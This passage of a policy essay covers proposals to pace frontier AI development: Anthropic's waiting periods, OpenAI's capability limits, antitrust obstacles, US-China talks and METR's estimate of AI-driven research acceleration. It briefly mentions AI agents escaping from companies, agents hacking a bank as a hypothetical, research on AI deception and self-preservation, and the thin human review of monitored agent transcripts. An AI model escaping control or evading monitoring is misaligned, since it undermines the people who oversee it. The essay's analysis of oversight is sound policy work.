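3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

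The steps don't have to happen in that order, but the other two are hard to check without the first. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence.

That second essay, published on November 30, outlines a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also impose a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and create a way to pace frontier development as a whole. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he thinks is infeasible.

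Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but objects to the strategy behind them. Anthropic's attempt to lead a "race to the top" also makes everyone go faster. If even Anthropic's practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the example it sets is not worth the added speed. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in front, but thinks the example is then less powerful.

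### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called this experimental. Reuters noted that it is well short of the 60 to 90 days he wants in law (cited in Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

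Suppose each generation of models takes 90 days to build with the help of the one before, so four generations take about 12 months. If all work stopped during the wait before using each new model, a 14-day wait would extend the total to about 14 months, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would extend it to 20 to 24 months. The real delays would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the previous model. A company acting alone has a clear reason to choose the shorter wait, since its rivals don't have to wait at all.

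Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the weights from theft and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 staff to safety. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

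This delay is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses in August and September, which followed accidents. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, caused the delay. But it was one company's decision about its own schedule. It shows that a strong competitor can tolerate losing six weeks, but it provides very little evidence about whether competitors can make a deal.

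### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

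A limit needs a measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the cube root of 64. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is attractive for a treaty because anyone with access to the models can compute the same number from the same text without agreeing on what intelligence is.

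Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy for developers to game, and would push them toward more reinforcement learning. A model can become a much better programmer through reinforcement learning without getting better at predicting ordinary text. A developer might also train a model to predict the test text badly without changing its other abilities.

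Kaplan's last objection is the most serious. The 1972 missile agreement limited launchers, so both countries added warheads. A limit on perplexity could similarly lead developers to focus on whatever perplexity doesn't measure. Reinforcement learning is also the stage that OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face attack. Adding tests of programming, hacking and AI research would cover more of the abilities that matter, but it would give companies more to argue about. Even so, a workable limit would have to begin with the kind of steps already taken: two close rivals were publicly discussing a common measure, and one had published its numbers.

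### Why companies can't simply make a deal

Even if companies agreed on a yardstick, American competition law might stop them from agreeing on a limit. It generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they produce, because such deals usually raise prices or deprive customers of better products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. Agreements to hold back a technology can hurt the public, so courts have reason to be suspicious of them.

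Good intentions may not protect an agreement between rivals in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court said that whether competition was harmful was a question for Congress.

Antitrust law still allows a company to slow down on its own, and it allows rivals to lobby together for a law that slows them all. They can probably also share research on safety tests. The legal risk is much greater if they promise each other not to release a model before a certain date, or not to train one above a certain size. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The simplest solution is a law that sets the limit itself. Congress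 could also exempt a specific safety agreement from antitrust law and have officials check that the companies don't use their meetings to fix prices.

So even a voluntary deal between American companies depends on Washington, where many officials think a slowdown would help China. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call in September. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has shaped its regulation for its own benefit.

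The charge has some merit. A start-up would find audits and embedded evaluators much harder to pay for than Anthropic would, and a limit on how fast anyone may advance protects whoever is ahead when it begins. But rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare most start-ups and cost the leaders most. Like Karpf's criticism, the charge is mainly a reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules.

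### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Just before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left export controls on chips out of the talks.

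The summit produced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and says both leaders agreed to use that term. The Chinese announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the term AI. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

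The US and China agreed to a superintelligence dialogue and an incident channel, but the White House didn't define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In mid-November it still wasn't public who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

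Those details matter because each government has reasons to keep quiet. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese bank. A warning could help the bank limit the damage, but giving one would mean admitting fault and revealing something about what the agents can do. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, called for the November talks to settle which events each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. It also called for a shared definition of a major risk, because later rules would depend on one.

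US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

The November exchange may not have taken place as a separate meeting, although Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least minimum guardrails but hadn't defined them, and that he opposed strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's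 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. On November 24, a commentary in the Chinese business press still described the exchange as planned for that month. The exchange has produced no publicly known document.

The clearest result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said on November 20 that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance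 would be hard to check, because an officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour is "involved" in every strike, and satellite images can't show how long the officer spent on each.

### China's reasons for doubt

In a November 24 commentary for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri welcomes the incident channel but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the United States and China to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

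Amodei's version of a slowdown gives Beijing more to object to. He wants China to cooperate on safety while America keeps its export controls and its lead. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that China would be agreeing to stay behind. In the commentary, state media asked for China to take a full part in discussions about AI and for more countries to have a say. Those requests are hard to reconcile with terms set by the United States.

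Export controls could protect America's lead, allowing its companies to delay without falling behind. But America would then be slowing down alone. To get China to join, it would need to offer something in return, such as access to safety research, a share of AI's benefits or a gradual relaxation of the controls as inspections prove reliable.

### The Paris Call

Some governments have tried to start with an agreement among willing countries and companies. On November 9, six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to alert one another to serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United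 States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

An agreement without either of the two leading countries can't set the pace of frontier AI development. It could still be useful if companies get used to sharing alerts and work out practical questions, such as what counts as serious, before Washington and Beijing do.

### What is binding and what anyone can check

Little of this is binding. California, New York and the European Union have laws on advanced AI, but these mainly require developers to assess and disclose risks, and don't limit the pace of development.

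| Step | Status in early December 2026 | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Voluntary, under way | What the evaluators see and may publish |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary, experimental | Dates, if evaluators can see them |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | One company's decision | Roughly, from when the model appears |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed law | Nothing until Congress acts |
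| OpenAI's limits | Proposal | Test scores, once companies agree on a test |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed, details not public | Whether an incident that becomes public had gone unreported |
| Humans in military AI decisions | Declared by Bessent | Almost nothing |
| Paris Call | Voluntary pledge | Whether signers publish outside tests |

Others can most easily check the steps that a single company took alone, while agreements between rivals are mostly declarations. A declaration can come before actual limits, as it did with nuclear weapons, where the first limits followed years of talks. But the biological weapons ban was also a declaration, and it was far more formal than anything the two countries have agreed on AI.

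### What would show that agreement is possible

More signatures on general statements would reveal little about whether rivals would slow down, because signing requires little of a company. It would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI or Google adopted a waiting period as long as Anthropic's and let outside evaluators confirm the dates, especially if it did so while behind, since a company that is ahead gives up less by waiting.

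Another good sign would be a formal opinion from the Justice Department that it wouldn't challenge a specific safety agreement. Companies can already ask for such an opinion. If the department refused, the companies would at least know that they needed Congress to act, and could stop blaming each other for the lack of a deal.

A small trial inspection would be more useful to America and China than a sweeping promise. Each government could let the other's experts count the chips in one data centre that has no military use, to test whether they can do it without learning any secrets. If that worked, the two countries could try ten data centres. If it failed even at a site that neither country cares much about, a treaty covering every data centre would have little chance of success.

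The incident channel may provide an earlier test. AI agents have already escaped from American companies more than once, and another escape is likely. If American officials tell Beijing about it before journalists report it, and Chinese officials do the same for Washington when a Chinese model escapes, each government will have given its rival embarrassing information because the agreement required it.

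## How soon does the chance to act run out?

Countries needed years of talks to agree on the first limits on nuclear weapons, and an inspection scheme for AI chips would probably take years too. That would be soon enough if people can still change the course of the transition in 2040, but if the chance runs out in 2028, most of what governments and companies proposed in 2026 will take effect too late.

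### How fast Anthropic is moving

The best evidence on speed comes from one company, Anthropic, where a METR team worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

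METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included.

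METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover details of the bottlenecks, so readers are least able to test the finding that matters most for 2027. Two other reasons for caution are that models are close to the maximum score on many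 of the benchmarks, and that an ordinary year would look fast by comparison if 2024 and early 2025 were unusually slow.

METR's people did not expect this result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

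People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 experiment, AI made experienced programmers take 19% longer on their tasks, though they believed it had made them faster. A year later, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding programmers up but couldn't say by how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part.

### Anthropic's own figures

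Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude helped produce the estimate. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, messages and documents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and that a separate Claude model rated AI's part in them on a six-level scale. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

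A Claude model might rate Claude too highly, and leading a quarter of the tasks doesn't make progress a quarter faster. The rise since February is more informative than the level, because a rater that overrated Claude equally in both months couldn't have produced the rise.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August it wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's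 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

On November 9 Anthropic published a judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. A threshold that includes expectations about future models gives an earlier warning, which is useful if the response takes years.

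### A two-year law at double speed

Suppose a law takes two years to pass. At double speed, AI would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in four years, or in six if the pace doubled again after the first year. At 1.4 times the old speed, METR's figure for all developers, it would make 2.8 years' worth. A law written around the models of December 2026 could describe systems nobody used any more by the time it passed.

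Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, gave her own opinion of it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Suppose compute and better algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple what they did before.

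Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. That is equivalent to Anthropic's researchers having ten days for every day that passes outside. Staff there informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, though the 2025 experiment is a reason not to rely on that figure.

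If each new model speeds up research more than the last, the acceleration compounds, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, if the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, every further doubling of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, even before ideas get harder to find. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect will be stronger.

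### What forecasters expect

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13 he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) attributes this change mainly to how quickly AI had started solving famous mathematical problems. Mathematicians value new concepts at least as much as answers, and AI has produced few new concepts. But AI companies mostly want to know which training recipe works, so he thinks a system that only solves well-defined problems would help them even more than it helps mathematicians.

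Mathematics is an imperfect comparison for AI research because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while finding out whether a training recipe works may take thousands of chips. Another objection came from a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the gains Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. This weakens the case that AI will soon take over most office jobs more than it weakens a forecast about AI research.

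The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate with Kokotajlo published on November 27 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, is even more worried about the coming year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz 2026).

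| Forecaster | Forecast | A two-year law begun now |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | One in three within a year for AI able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | At least a one-in-three chance of being too late |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% before 2029 for AI better than any expert | Probably too late |
| Patel | The same by 2030, perhaps in 2027 | In time, with little to spare |
| Erdil | About 20% before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation | About an 80% chance of being in time |

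The last column uses the forecast event as a rough stand-in for the point of no return. People could lose most of their influence earlier, for example because a race had become impossible to stop, or they could keep it for longer. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't worried expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

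*My AI Opinions*, which predates METR's study, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. It also estimates the time from AGI to the point where people have lost any plausible chance of stopping a hostile AI, with a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. If the two estimates were independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 and that point coming within three years of AGI would be about 6%. The real figure is probably higher, since whatever brought AGI early would probably shorten that time too.

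Erdil's forecast allows the most time of any in the table, but even on that forecast, a law that takes two years has a one-in-five chance of coming too late.

### Reasons to start now

Most of the early dangers don't require superintelligence. Companies are already racing, chips are spreading and armies are adopting AI, all with today's models. If superintelligence is 14 years away, these problems have 14 years to get worse, so a long forecast is no reason to ignore them. Gradual disempowerment, in particular, would have much more time to progress.

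Opposition to limits is also likely to grow with the money at stake. A limit on AI-led research would have threatened far less money in 2024 than it would now. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter and had promised to spend $895.4 billion on compute. That commitment equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs to keep growing fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without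 it.

Some people hope that a frightening accident will overcome this opposition. *My AI Opinions* gives only a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, an AI disaster or near-disaster will scare people as much as the September 11 attacks did. Governments would also need to have inspectors and a draft law ready beforehand, since the fear might fade before they could prepare either.

### Reasons to wait

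In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers would have learned little from the models of that time. But governments could have used the three years since then to build a register of AI chips and train inspectors, neither of which required a capable model. His argument is a reason not to pause too early, but it doesn't justify delaying preparation. Waiting for good evidence also leaves less time to use it, because the models became informative at about the time they began to speed up their own development.

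Acting on a wrong forecast can do harm. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would probably outperform them within five years. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists, and they would have had too few if medical schools had followed his advice. A long pause in AI development based on a mistaken forecast could delay new medicines, and it would make people less likely to believe the next warning.

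The evidence on misaligned AI is also thinner than the warnings suggest. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation. They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", mostly because the experiments were too artificial. The studies covered models only up to mid-2025, and the team expects such evidence to keep lagging behind the newest systems. A realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be too dangerous to run. The team recommends steady investment in better tests rather than dismissal or short-term alarm.

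Another risk, that early rules will outlive their purpose, doesn't appear to be the main danger so far. President Biden's 2023 order made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has a similar threshold that the European Commission can change without a new law. The risk applies more to treaties and large agencies, which are harder to change.

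How much these objections matter depends on the cost of the measure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and that people will know within a year whether it is. An inspection scheme has an 80% chance of being ready in time if work begins now, and a 70% chance if it begins in a year. Starting now gives a 40% chance that the danger is real and the scheme averts it, against 35% for waiting, a gain of five percentage points. Waiting halves the expected cost, because there is a 50% chance that the scheme will prove unnecessary. Starting now is therefore better if averting the danger is worth more than ten times the cost of the scheme. A register of chips should easily meet that condition, but a worldwide halt might not. If people would learn nothing during the year, perhaps because companies redact their findings, there is no reason to delay either measure.

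### What to prepare on any forecast

The easiest step is to let someone in government see the evidence. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full version of METR's report within months. They need to know soon if the acceleration is real, and can stop worrying about it otherwise.

Finding the chips and funding research on inspections also makes sense whether the forecast is short or long. The work is urgent on a short forecast, and on a long one better algorithms will keep weakening any limit on compute, so a late start achieves less for the same money. Better tests of AI systems are useful on both forecasts, and Uuk and colleagues note that tests of persuasion or self-copying also help against human criminals. Legislatures could also pass emergency powers now that take effect only if agreed measurements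 reach a certain level, and that expire unless renewed.

Other choices depend on the forecast. Someone who shares Christiano's view should want an immediate pause on new frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up, even if officials have to improvise the rules. Someone who shares Erdil's view can put more into treaties, tax reform and training new researchers. Patel says Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than he had expected, including that society needs a sensible plan. He adds that America should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty.

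### What would change the estimate

The forecasters have made predictions that people can check within a year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by the end of that year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Suppose someone is evenly split between a fast view that gives superintelligence a 60% chance in 2027 and a slow view that gives it 5%. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, their confidence in the fast view should fall from 50% to about 30%, which is still too high to dismiss it.

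The share of research that Claude leads will give an earlier signal. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. If the share stalls below half, the slower forecasts will look more likely. The figure for all developers is lower, so Anthropic may be unusual. It would help to know whether METR finds the same acceleration at OpenAI and Google.

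*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) offers a stricter test, which counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. No company will try that, but one could hand a single project entirely to AI for a month and compare it with a similar project that kept its researchers.

People's ability to step in also depends on how much of AI agents' work they see. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work for a closer look and passes about 50 of them to a person. If the agents' work grows tenfold and people still read 50 transcripts a week, the share they review will fall to a tenth of what it is now.
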